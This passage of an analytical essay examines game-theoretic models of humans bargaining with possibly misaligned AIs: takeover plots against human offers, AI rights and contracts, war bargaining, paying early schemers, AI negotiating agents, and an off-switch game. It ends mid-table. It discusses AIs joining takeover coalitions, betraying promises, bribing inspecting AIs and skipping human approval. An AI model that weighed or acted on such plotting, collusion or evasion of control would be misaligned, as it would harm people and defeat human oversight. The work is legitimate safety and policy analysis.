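Suppose the plot has a 30% chance of succeeding and, if it does, a 60% chance that the AI's partners keep their promise to give it half of everything. Humans offer the AI a tenth, and it believes there is a 90% chance that it will receive it. The AI gets nothing if the plot fails or if either side breaks its promise.

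Utility measures how much a player values an outcome. If the AI's utility is linear, half of everything is worth five times as much to it as a tenth. The plot is worth 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09 and the offer is worth 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the AI has no reason to prefer either.

Suppose the AI's utility is the square root of its share, so that each extra piece is worth less than the one before. Half of everything is then worth 0.707 and a tenth is worth 0.316. The plot is worth 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.707 = 0.127, and the offer is worth more than twice that, at 0.9 × 0.316 = 0.285. Humans could win over this AI by offering just over 2 per cent of everything.

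In the table, the plot's chance of success rises while the other numbers stay the same. The offer of a tenth is always worth 0.09 with linear utility and 0.285 with square-root utility. The last two columns give the share humans would have to offer to match the plot.

| Chance that the plot succeeds | Value of plot, linear | Value of plot, square root | Matching offer, linear | Matching offer, square root |
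|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.127 | 10% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.212 | 17% | 6% |
| 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.284 | 22% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.382 | 30% | 18% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.424 | 33% | 22% |

The AI with linear utility joins the plot once the chance of success exceeds 0.3, while the AI with square-root utility stays with humans until the chance reaches about 0.67. Even if the plot were certain to succeed, humans could make the AI a better offer with a third of everything or less, because it trusts them more than it trusts its partners.

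That advantage disappears if the AIs also learn to make firm agreements. If the plot is sure to succeed and the partners are sure to keep their word, humans would have to offer 56 per cent to the AI with linear utility and 62 per cent to the one with square-root utility. The second AI is now harder to win over because it is risk-averse and the plot has become the safer choice.

Humans' credibility also matters. With the original numbers, the AI with square-root utility prefers the offer if it thinks humans are at least 40 per cent likely to honour it, while the AI with linear utility must think this at least 90 per cent likely.

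These sums show what the AI would choose, which may differ from what humans would get. An AI that planned to accept the human offer and betray humans later, as Ruthenis expects, would find the offer even more attractive than the table suggests. The sums also leave out the AI's option of rejecting both the plot and the offer. An AI that could carry on undisturbed might do that, which would often suit humans well enough.

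### How likely humans are to have an aligned ally

Humans would have less need to buy help if some of the AIs already shared their values. In *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein ask whether the future will belong to one superintelligence or several, and which would be safer. They imagine that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats the others, humanity has roughly a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them would advocate for humans, and humans might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

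Most of the draft concerns which of these futures is more likely. In its simplest model, the first AI needs time to prepare an attack, while the second starts later and needs time to prepare a defence. The first AI wins outright if its attack is ready before the second AI's defence. If the second AI starts 60 days later on average, and preparation takes an average of 6 days for the attack and 3 for the defence, the first AI almost certainly wins. If the average delay is 15 days and the attack takes 30, with the defence still 3, its chance is about 0.3 per cent.

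Adding more AIs makes a single winner less likely, because the leader has to beat every one of them. Uncertainty about who is ahead also makes a single winner less likely, because an AI that might be behind has more reason to defend itself and less reason to attack.

If each of twenty AIs independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the probability that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. But the chances may not be independent. Demski pointed out that even hundreds of companies would be training their AIs with similar methods on similar data, and that text written by one AI can end up in another's training data and make their behavior more alike. If a common training method has a flaw that produces misaligned goals, every AI trained with that method may end up with them.

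The next table compares three cases. In each one, every AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, and the average number of aligned AIs is two.

| How the twenty AIs are related | At least one aligned | At least five aligned |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Four developers with five AIs each, and each developer's AIs all aligned or all misaligned | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| All twenty aligned or all misaligned | 0.10 | 0.10 |

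Similar training greatly reduces the chance that humans have any ally, but it raises the chance that they have several. Which effect matters more depends on what humans need the allies for. One aligned AI might be enough to expose a plot if it knew about the plot and humans believed its warning, but it would probably not be enough to win a fight against nineteen others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves write that humanity's survival may require a "critical mass" of aligned AIs.

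Counting AIs also ignores how powerful each one is. Aligning an AI may make it slower to build or less capable, a drawback researchers call the alignment tax, so the aligned AIs could be among the weakest. Kokotajlo thinks it may be acceptable for weaker AIs to be misaligned, but not for the most powerful ones. Humans would also have to work out which AIs were their allies, since a misaligned AI has a strong incentive to claim to be one.

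Having more AIs also creates dangers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humans could become civilian casualties if the AIs fought a long war, and a few friendly AIs might not be able to prevent that. They also assume in their models that AIs do not bargain with each other, because each would have reasons to hide its strength and to break a deal when it could gain by attacking. If AIs could overcome those problems, several would be more likely to coexist, but they would also more easily agree on a settlement without humans.

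Drexler counts on variety among AIs to disrupt collusion. According to the draft, though, the more AIs differ from one another, the harder it may be to align them all with the same method.

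## The view that law and trade keep humans in the game

Humans would not need allies among the AIs if the AIs obeyed laws that also protected people. The economist Robin Hanson made this argument in a 2009 blog post, excerpted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*. He compares living alongside robots far more capable than people to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. If the robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with people, humans could live on their savings. They would own only a small part of a very rich world, but Hanson expects the income from it to pay for a comfortable life.

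The argument depends on law being hard to apply selectively. An AI that owned a factory would want courts to protect owners, and if a court let stronger AIs take people's land, every weaker AI that owned land would worry. The law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the encouraging example of American courts, which enforce the contracts of foreign companies and of immigrants who cannot vote. Few governments tax either group so heavily that these rights become worthless.

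But governments have also enforced the law selectively. In the 1830s American courts protected settlers' property while the federal government drove the Cherokee off their land, despite treaties and a Supreme Court ruling in their favour. Foreign investors are safer partly because a country that robs them will attract no more of them. Humanity would retire only once, so AIs could rob it without deterring later retirees.

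Dai raises a different objection in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. AIs that could merge would have no reason to use law to keep the peace among themselves, so there would be no law to extend to humans. He concludes that trying to carry today's legal institutions into the age of AI would probably be futile.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studies the economics of AI, answers that the ability to coordinate grows gradually. He expects humans to hand over control when AIs coordinate only modestly better than people do, so power would become concentrated slowly enough for people to notice and pull back. He adds that a group that coordinates unusually well would not necessarily bring down the legal system, because working within the law usually takes fewer resources than fighting, even for the powerful.

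One critic replied that gradual growth does not stop AIs from eventually acting as a single agent. Hanson's retirees would need protection long after the handover. If Barnett is right, people would have time to build institutions that they share with AIs, but those institutions would have to survive as the AIs needed them less.

### Contracts as a way out of conflict

Hanson's robots have a legal system of their own, but today's AIs are property and have no legal rights. Salib and Goldstein argue that this lack of rights makes conflict likely. If an AI's goals partly differ from its company's, the company loses money whenever the AI pursues the goals they don't share, so the company will want to retrain or replace it. The AI would then fail to achieve its goals, which gives it a reason to resist, and the police and the army would side with the company. Whichever side attacked would have to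 expect a counterattack, so each would try to disable the other permanently.

The table shows their model of this situation, with the AIs' payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

The conflict between humans and AIs is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking and 0 by holding back. If humans hold back, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack. The numbers are based on the assumptions that war destroys a great deal and that attacking is better than being caught defending. Threats of punishment do not deter the AIs, because they already expect humans to shut them down or rewrite their goals.

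A right not to be deleted might seem the obvious remedy. In one version of the model, humans still make AIs work for them but treat them well enough that obeying is worth 1,500 to the AIs and 3,500 to humans. The AIs then prefer obeying to war, which is worth 1,000 to them, and humans prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone, which is worth 3,000 to humans.

The remedy is fragile because it only moves value from one side to the other. Suppose a surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, so the two sides have only 3,999 to divide when humans exploit AIs that don't fight back. The AIs need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AIs to leaving them alone, so no division satisfies both. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right whenever AIs' work became more valuable.

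Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that the two sides can create new value. Their example of a sale has the same payoffs as the Prisoner's Dilemma between A and B, so without courts the buyer and seller do not trade, and each gets 1 instead of 3. If a court makes a cheater pay damages, cheating brings 2 instead of 5, and both do better by keeping their word. An AI could then supply a vaccine in return for computer time. Property rights would let it keep what it earned, and the right to sue would protect it from people who threatened to destroy it unless it worked cheaply.

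No court could enforce a contract not to overthrow the courts, so the proposal relies on the gains from many small trades adding up. At 3 per trade, each side earns more from 1,667 trades than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack. This count ignores discounting, which is when players value later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just require more trades, but discounting can also cap the total value of trade.

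Suppose there is a fixed chance, r, after each trade that some outside event ends all dealings. The series of trades is then worth 3/r, which exceeds 5,000 only if r is below 0.06 per cent. If the two sides trade once a day, peace can survive a yearly risk of breakdown of almost 20 per cent. If they trade once a month, it can survive only a risk below 1 per cent. Trade therefore protects humans better when it is frequent and both sides expect it to last.

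Even when trade is worth more than an attack, peace is not the only equilibrium. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side does best to cooperate if the other will cooperate and to attack if the other will attack. Suppose a side that trades gets 6,000 if the other also trades and nothing if the other attacks. A side that attacks gets 5,000 if the other trades and 1,000 if both attack. Trading is the better choice only if the other side is at least 50 per cent likely to trade. If lasting trade is worth 10,000 to each side instead, a probability of 17 per cent is enough.

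Studies of people give the proposal some support. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases could copy its members at will or expect to stop needing the other.

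Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to AIs of moderate power, which could do humans serious harm but could not easily defeat them. They also model all AIs as a single player. If there were several, the AIs could trade with each other under the same laws, and they might still gain more by joining against humans than by trading with humans. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that easy coordination among copies of an AI could remove the protection that law and trade give humans. They advise against giving AIs rights to reproduce, to improve themselves or to keep their activities private.

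Rights could also make AIs more dangerous by letting them buy weapons, influence and computing power. Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI with property has something to lose, so the law could prohibit such purchases and punish violations with fines or exclusion from markets. They add that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst the rights delay a conflict, though they admit the delay could make it more destructive. The claim that it would attack anyway depends on the payoff table. If an AI without rights would have kept working peacefully, giving it wealth could create a new danger.

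### Why the two sides might fail to make a deal

Humans and AIs might have reason to avoid war even if they had nothing to trade. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* starts from the bargaining model of war, which political scientists use to explain why most disputes between countries end without fighting. War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so there should be some division that both prefer to fighting.

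Suppose AIs would win a war for control of everything with probability 0.9, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.05 of the prize by fighting. War is then worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 to the AIs and 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 to humans, so any deal that gives the AIs between 0.85 and 0.95 is better for both sides than war. In Goldstein's version, war destroys a fraction of the prize instead. If it destroys a tenth, war is worth 0.81 to the AIs and 0.09 to humans, so both sides do better with a deal that gives the AIs between 0.81 and 0.91.

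In the version with fixed costs, humans get between 5 and 15 per cent. Where the deal falls within that range depends on factors such as each side's patience and outside options. Even 5 per cent could be plenty, since it would equal today's entire economy if the total had grown twentyfold. But the guaranteed share shrinks as AIs become stronger. If they would win with probability 0.99 at a cost of 0.01 to each side, humans are guaranteed nothing and can get at most 2 per cent.

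Disagreement about who would win can eliminate the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. If humans think the AIs have only a 60 per cent chance of winning, they expect war to be worth 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35 and will not let the AIs have more than 0.65. The AIs, who put their own chance at 90 per cent, will not take less than 0.85. Since war would lose each side 0.05, no deal is possible once the AIs' estimate of their chances exceeds the humans' estimate by more than 10 percentage points.

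Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AIs. Humans and AIs have never fought a war, and there is no obvious way to estimate an AI's chance of winning one from its benchmark scores. AIs may also analyse the evidence differently from people, and many people may assume that an AI could never be a serious opponent. Each side has a reason to bluff about its strength, and the other would find it hard to detect the bluff.

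Rapid changes in power cause a problem even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose humans and AIs have a prize worth 1 to divide today and another tomorrow, and the winner of a war today takes both. Humans would win with a probability of 0.7 today but only 0.1 tomorrow, and each side again loses 0.05 by fighting. Fighting today is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.05 = 1.35 to humans. If they wait, the AIs will insist on at least 0.85 of tomorrow's prize, so humans can get at most 0.15 of it. Even if the AIs gave up all of today's prize, humans would have only 1.15, which is less than they expect from fighting today.

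Both sides would gain if the AIs could credibly promise humans 0.4 tomorrow on top of everything today. Humans would get 1.4 and the AIs 0.6, compared with the 0.55 they would get from war. But by tomorrow the AIs could get 0.85 by fighting, so humans have no reason to believe the promise. Humans therefore attack while they are still ahead, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

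Goldstein expects large shifts of this kind because AIs improve with more data and computing power, sometimes suddenly, and may eventually improve themselves. He cites work by the political scientist James Fearon suggesting that rational opponents may be able to keep bargaining through a gradual shift but not a sudden one. Some of the things humans and AIs would most want to bargain over also change the balance of power. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, and humans who let an AI improve itself become weaker relative to it.

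Opponents can also agree to limit a war, but they have to know where the limits are. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that they rely on focal points, obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to recognise, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If one side ignores the limits while the other respects them, the first gets 0.3 and the second gets nothing. Respecting the limits is worthwhile only if the other side is at least 50 per cent likely to do so.

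Many of the usual focal points would be missing. AIs may have no civilians for humans to spare in return for AIs sparing human civilians, and no territory with a border both sides could respect. AI data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city with a group of computers that humans would destroy in retaliation.

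He also proposes better tests of what AIs can do, limits on how fast they improve, and AIs that reason more like people. He suggests building AIs that differ widely from one another too, so that they would find it harder to act together. The last two proposals conflict to some extent, since AIs that all reasoned like people would also reason like each other.

### What humans could sell

The peace that Salib and Goldstein describe depends on humans having something that AIs want to buy. At first that could be land, power stations or computer chips, but humans can sell these only once. After that, they would have to sell their labor.

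People are quickly losing their lead in some kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5 per cent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent at high effort. The index covers work that people can do on a computer from home, so it gives little information about physical work such as repairing machines.

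Trade between people and AIs could continue even if AIs became better at everything. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others do by performing it. Suppose an AI and a person can each produce designs or repair machines. If the person gives up fewer designs for each repair, the person has a comparative advantage in repairs, even if the AI is faster at both tasks.

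| One hour of | Designs | or repairs | Designs given up per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computer time | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Human work | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is better at both tasks, but it could make five designs in the time it takes to do one repair. If it gives a person two designs to do the repair instead, it comes out three designs ahead. The person gets four designs for an hour of repairs, rather than the one they could have made in that hour. Any rate between 0.5 and 5 designs per repair benefits both.

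Salib and Goldstein, following the economist Noah Smith, argue that such trade could last however capable AIs became. For that to happen, AIs must always have a better use for some scarce resource, and humans must not use much of it themselves. An AI short of advanced chips could hire people to maintain its machines, since people don't need those chips to live. But an AI short of energy would have a reason to take the energy that people live on.

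Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to grow, in general, as AIs become more powerful, but this depends on which skills improve. If the AI in the example could make 1,000 designs an hour but still do only 20 repairs, each repair would be worth up to 50 designs to it. If it could do 100 repairs an hour but still make only 100 designs, a repair would be worth no more than one design.

Comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage either. With the numbers in the table, the AI could do two repairs in six minutes, so it would never pay more than ten designs for a person's hour. A person who needed twelve designs an hour to cover food and housing could not live on that, even though both sides would gain from every trade. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but most of them no longer earned enough to cover their feed.

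*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models wages in an economy where computing power keeps growing and can do every kind of work. In the model, a worker's wage cannot exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace that worker, but average wages still end up higher than they were before such AI existed. Some workers could still lose a lot even though the average rises. The model also assumes that the computing power needed for each task eventually stops falling, and wages could keep falling if it did not.

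Workers' share of total income falls towards zero even though their wages do not. Restrepo puts the computing power of a human brain at up to 10¹⁸ operations a second, so ten billion people would supply about 10²⁸. He cites an estimate that machines could eventually supply 10⁵⁴, which would make people's contribution about one part in 10²⁶. Almost all income would go to whoever owned the machines. People could still be rich if they owned them, which is why Hanson's argument concerns property rather than jobs.

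Restrepo's model also undermines the idea that trade would give AIs a reason to keep the peace. When computing power is scarce, AIs in the example might make only designs and get all their repairs from people. As computing power grows, the AIs start to do repairs as well, and a repair comes to trade for five designs, the number they give up by doing one themselves. People then earn the full ten designs an hour, but the AIs gain nothing by hiring them.

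If computers take part in every kind of work, total output in the long run is A × (Q + L), where Q is the amount of computing power, L is the amount needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output per unit of computing power. Humanity's marginal contribution, A × L, is positive, but workers receive all of it. The owners of the computers receive A × Q whether or not anybody works, so AIs that owned the computers would lose no income if they lost all human workers.

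Restrepo expects that AIs might permanently leave some work to people, perhaps in hospitality or crafts, because the economy can grow without more of it. Fortune (2026) summarised this as most human work not being important enough to replace. People could earn a wage from such work, but its unimportance would do little to protect them from an AI that wanted their land. Restrepo's model is of a competitive market in which workers are paid what they add, so it does not address whether a stronger party would take what it wanted by force.

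Suppose the energy and land that support a person for an hour could instead run the AI for twelve minutes, long enough to make twenty designs. An hour of the person's work is worth at most ten designs to the AI. An AI that could take those resources safely and with little effort would gain by doing so, even though hiring the person is better than doing the repairs itself.

A common reply is that a very powerful AI would give up almost nothing by sparing humans. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* puts Earth's share of the Sun's light at about 4.5 parts in ten billion, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction of the light. The AI would still need a reason to leave the gap. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Bernard Arnault, who would not give someone even that small a fraction of his wealth just because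 he could spare it. If AIs had to respect property to live with one another, the law might supply that reason where trade did not.

### Promises that AIs could believe

Peaceful trade also requires AIs to believe that humans will keep their word. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs rights early, as soon as AIs can benefit from them and before AIs become dangerous. Humans could make weak AIs work for nothing, so sharing the proceeds would be a costly signal, one that people would be unlikely to send unless they meant to cooperate later.

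The signal may be weaker than they suggest. It would cost humans little while AIs earned little, so it might not show what humans would do when far more was at stake. Salib and Goldstein also reassure readers that humans could still reverse early rights, because people would probably unite to override them if AIs did something frightening. But AIs have less reason to rely on rights that humans can easily take back.

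Other proposals need no change in the law. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris suggest paying misaligned AIs for their help while they are still too weak to seize power. Developers may soon replace such an AI with a stronger one that has different goals, so it has a reason to accept a modest offer. The AI cannot sue if it isn't paid, but a human trustee could hold the money under a contract between people, which courts already enforce. The AI would still have to tell a real offer from a test, since developers often invent situations to see how their models behave.

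Anthropic made a narrower promise in November 2025, when it committed to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, so keeping them makes it possible to run the model again. Storing them costs little, which makes the promise easier to believe. But the promise resembles the right not to be deleted in Salib and Goldstein's model, and an AI that wanted resources for its own goals would gain little from it.

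Humans could also increase what AIs would lose by attacking them, so that each side depended less on the other's promises. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple advanced chip production in an emergency. In the bargaining example, increasing the AIs' war losses from 0.05 to 0.2 lowers the smallest share they would accept from 0.85 to 0.7, which raises the most humans could get from 0.15 to 0.3. The threat would work only while AIs needed the chip factories and could not disable the system first.

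## The view that humans can take part through AI representatives

Even if the law protected people's property, they could still be at a disadvantage when bargaining with AIs. An AI could read a thousand-page contract in seconds and negotiate with hundreds of parties overnight. People might overcome this disadvantage by having AI agents bargain for them.

Ruthenis argues that whoever takes part in most of the talks shapes the deal. Using AI representatives would also address part of this argument, because an agent working at the speed of the other AIs could attend every round.

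### How cheaper bargaining could help

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and its neighbours could settle their dispute by a private deal. Transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the other parties, agreeing terms and enforcing them, often prevent such deals. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents could greatly reduce these costs.

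Suppose a factory's smoke does $30 of harm a year to each of 10,000 residents, and a filter would cost $200,000 a year. The filter would prevent $300,000 of harm, so a deal could create a gain of $100,000. If bringing each resident into the deal takes $50 of time and legal fees, the bargaining costs $500,000 and nobody attempts it. If an agent can do the same work for $1 per resident, the bargaining costs $10,000 and leaves a gain of $90,000.

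Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), imagines every person having such an agent. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, the agent of a family whose child has asthma asks a high price for letting diesel lorries use their street. A delivery lorry's agent compares the price with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, all the agents drop their prices to clear the road. Krier also expects that thousands of residents' agents could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price to a polluter.

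Agents could also bargain for longer than people, who usually want to finish a negotiation because it takes up their time. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent is limited mainly by computing power. It could start looking for a summer rental a year and a half ahead and negotiate with many landlords at once. The other offers would give its principal a better disagreement point with each landlord.

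Making bargaining easier can create new problems for other people. If agents can write job applications for almost nothing, employers may receive so many that they struggle to find the right candidate. Firms may also make their prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues leave open how buyers and sellers would divide the gains, and they set aside superintelligence. Their argument is strongest for an economy in which most agents work for people and courts still enforce contracts.

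The division also depends on the rights people start with. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents must pay at least $20 each for the filter. If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory must either pay for the filter or persuade them to accept the smoke. The factory installs the filter in both cases, but the residents are at least $20 each better off in the second. Krier accepts that agents cannot settle who should start with which rights. He would begin with existing law and leave changes to democratic politics.

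Some people may also hold out for more money. Krier considers a developer who needs the consent of every homeowner in a neighbourhood. He suggests that each owner privately state the lowest payment they would accept, and that software use these figures to offer everyone the same price. He argues that nobody would gain by exaggerating, but the most reluctant owner could, because the price must be high enough for everyone to agree. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the developer would pay up to $120,000 in total. If all three are honest, the price is $30,000 each, but the third owner can raise it to $40,000 by lying. Krier also proposes a regular tax on the value that people claim, which would discourage exaggeration but also charge people who honestly value their homes very highly.

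### How faithful agents can produce a bad result

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models what happens when several people, called principals, let agents act for them. In a delegation game, the agents choose the actions, and each combination of actions gives one set of payoffs to the agents and another to their principals. A control problem occurs when an agent does not do what its principal wants, either because it has different aims or is not competent enough. A cooperation problem occurs when the agents work badly together, even if each serves its own principal well.

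In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. If both cars choose the same road, congestion lowers each payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Suppose each car's payoffs are exactly its passenger's. The table gives the first passenger's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second car takes motorway | Second car takes beach road |
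|---|---|---|
| **First car takes motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car takes beach road** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If one took the beach road instead, the average would be 4. Neither car has failed its passenger, but together they have produced a worse result than they could have. They could fix this by having the passenger on the motorway pay 2 to the other, which would leave both with 4.

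The loss can be much larger. Suppose two principals get 100 each if their agents cooperate and 1 each if both agents defect. If only one agent defects, its principal gets 101 and the other gets 0. Faithful agents will both defect, so each principal gets 99 less than if the agents had cooperated, in a game where payoffs range from 0 to 101. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can come arbitrarily close to the whole range, even when every agent serves its principal perfectly and the game has only one equilibrium.

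They also prove a limit on the loss. In the simplest case, the agents have the same payoffs as their principals and make no individual mistakes. Let w₀ be the average payoff in the worst equilibrium and w* the best average possible. Let C be the share of the gap between w₀ and w* that the agents close by cooperating. The principals then fall short of the best average by at most (1 − C)(w* − w₀). In the example with the cars, the gap is 4 − 3 = 1, so agents that close half of it bring the average to at least 3.5. The general version adds losses for agents whose aims differ from their principals' and for agents that make mistakes.

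Even perfect agents may not produce the best average outcome for people, because together they may give one principal's interests more weight than another's. The theory guarantees only that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse, and a deal that gave one person almost everything could meet that condition. In the model, every agent also has exactly one principal and only agents can act, so it leaves out people who overrule their agents and AIs that work for nobody.

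### Project Deal

Project Deal was Anthropic's market for employees' belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed the 69 participants about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each participant's agent received a budget of $100. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without asking the participants to approve anything.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most capable models available then. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Participants learned which market would count only after completing a survey. The market that counted was one of the two all-Opus markets. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and participants then exchanged the goods.

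The interviews took less than ten minutes, so the agents had little information about the people they represented. One agent bought a man the same snowboard he already owned. Still, most participants said they would take part again, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

The table compares people represented by Opus with people represented by Haiku.

| Measure | Result with Opus compared with Haiku |
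|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | about 2 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 7 percentage points higher, but not statistically significant |
| Satisfaction with a deal, out of 7 | 0.2 higher, but not statistically significant |
| Fairness rating, with 4 as the midpoint | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku |

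Both price differences were large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, a seller's broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. The estimated price differences may be somewhat too high if Opus agents were also better at finding promising deals.

In this market, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices.

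The evidence that people did not notice their disadvantage is weaker than the evidence that they had one. The fairness scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, so opposite complaints could cancel out in the average. A better test comes from the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. Seventeen preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. That split could easily be chance, but the group is too small to rule out a moderate ability to tell the difference.

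The participants were volunteers trading cheap belongings with colleagues, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive. Newer models have replaced both models it tested. Today's weaker models may well be better bargainers than Opus 4.5 was, but a person could still lose out if the other side's agent has also improved.

In response to concerns about inequality, Krier expects good agents to become cheap, notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and suggests public vouchers to give everybody a basic agent. But a bargaining agent, unlike a phone, may work less well when somebody else has a better one. Shahidi and colleagues add that if agents bargain better with more computing power, their price could rise with the stakes. A basic agent would then be least adequate in the most important negotiations.

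### Whether people can check their agents

Krier expects competition to keep agents loyal, because users would quickly identify and abandon bad ones. This works only if users can tell which agents are bad. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* describes a customer who is happy with the price an agent obtained but cannot see whether it was the best available or whether the agent had a reason to favour sponsored products.

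This risk depends partly on who owns the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that a user brings to many websites from one that a website supplies, which they compare to the shoes a bowling alley lends its customers. The website's agent may work better on that site because it has more data, but it may steer the user towards whatever the site's owner wants to sell. Websites could also block outside agents.

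An agent's work is easier to check on some tasks than on others. A person selling a house mostly cares about the price and how long the sale takes. A buyer may care about schools, noise, travel time and dozens of other things, and may be unable to describe them all to an agent in advance. The buyer would then find it hard to tell whether a poor choice was the agent's fault.

Comparing AI agents can reveal differences that a single user cannot see. Anthropic found the price gap by having different models sell the same items. A regulator or consumer group could run similar tests and publish the results, though companies might learn to make their agents perform well only on the tests.

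Individual users may have too little reason to do such checks. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models how reasonable decisions to rely on AI can add up to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which shared standards decline. Suppose 100 people use the same agent, and each person who checks its work spends $3 worth of effort and improves the agent by an amount worth 10 cents to every user. If everybody checks, each gains $10 at a cost of $3. But any one person saves $3 by not checking and loses only 10 cents, so nobody checks. Hila argues that communication and institutional rules can prevent this outcome. The work is theoretical, so it does not show how often this happens.

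Checking is harder still if the representative has aims of its own. In Yudkowsky's story about staples and paperclips, humans appoint one AI to inspect another's designs, and the second AI bribes the inspector. An AI could bribe a negotiator in the same way. The negotiator could then bring its principal a poor deal and argue convincingly that nothing better was possible.

People also have to decide how to treat other people's agents. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States about two games that involve dividing money. They rewarded participants for guessing the most common answer, so the study measured what people thought others would find appropriate. When the recipient could not refuse, participants judged a split less appropriate if a person had left the decision to a language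 model. When the recipient could refuse and leave both sides with nothing, participants found rejecting a model's offer more acceptable than rejecting a human's.

But participants did not consider it less appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf. People may therefore be more willing to accept agents that reject unfair offers for someone than agents that propose how to divide the money. Someone who has an agent make an offer to a human might have to offer more to get it accepted than if they made the offer themselves.

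### When several agents each accept human control

People could keep more control by requiring agents to wait for approval before important actions. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studies whether agents that would wait when acting alone would also wait in a group.

An agent in the model can act, wait for a human to decide, or switch itself off. If it is unsure whether an action is good, it has a reason to wait, because the human can stop the action if it is harmful. If the agent's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve, it prefers to wait when the average of that curve is between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β), where σ measures the agent's uncertainty and β measures how prone to error it thinks the human is. With σ = 2 and β = 1, the limits are −2 and 2, so an agent that expects an action to be worth 1.5 waits. If it thinks the human is more error-prone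 and β = 2, the limits shrink to −1 and 1, and the same agent acts without approval.

Competition can give an agent another reason not to wait. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two countries have AI systems that respond to cyberattacks. The first payoff in each cell is the first system's.

| | Second acts | Second waits | Second is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
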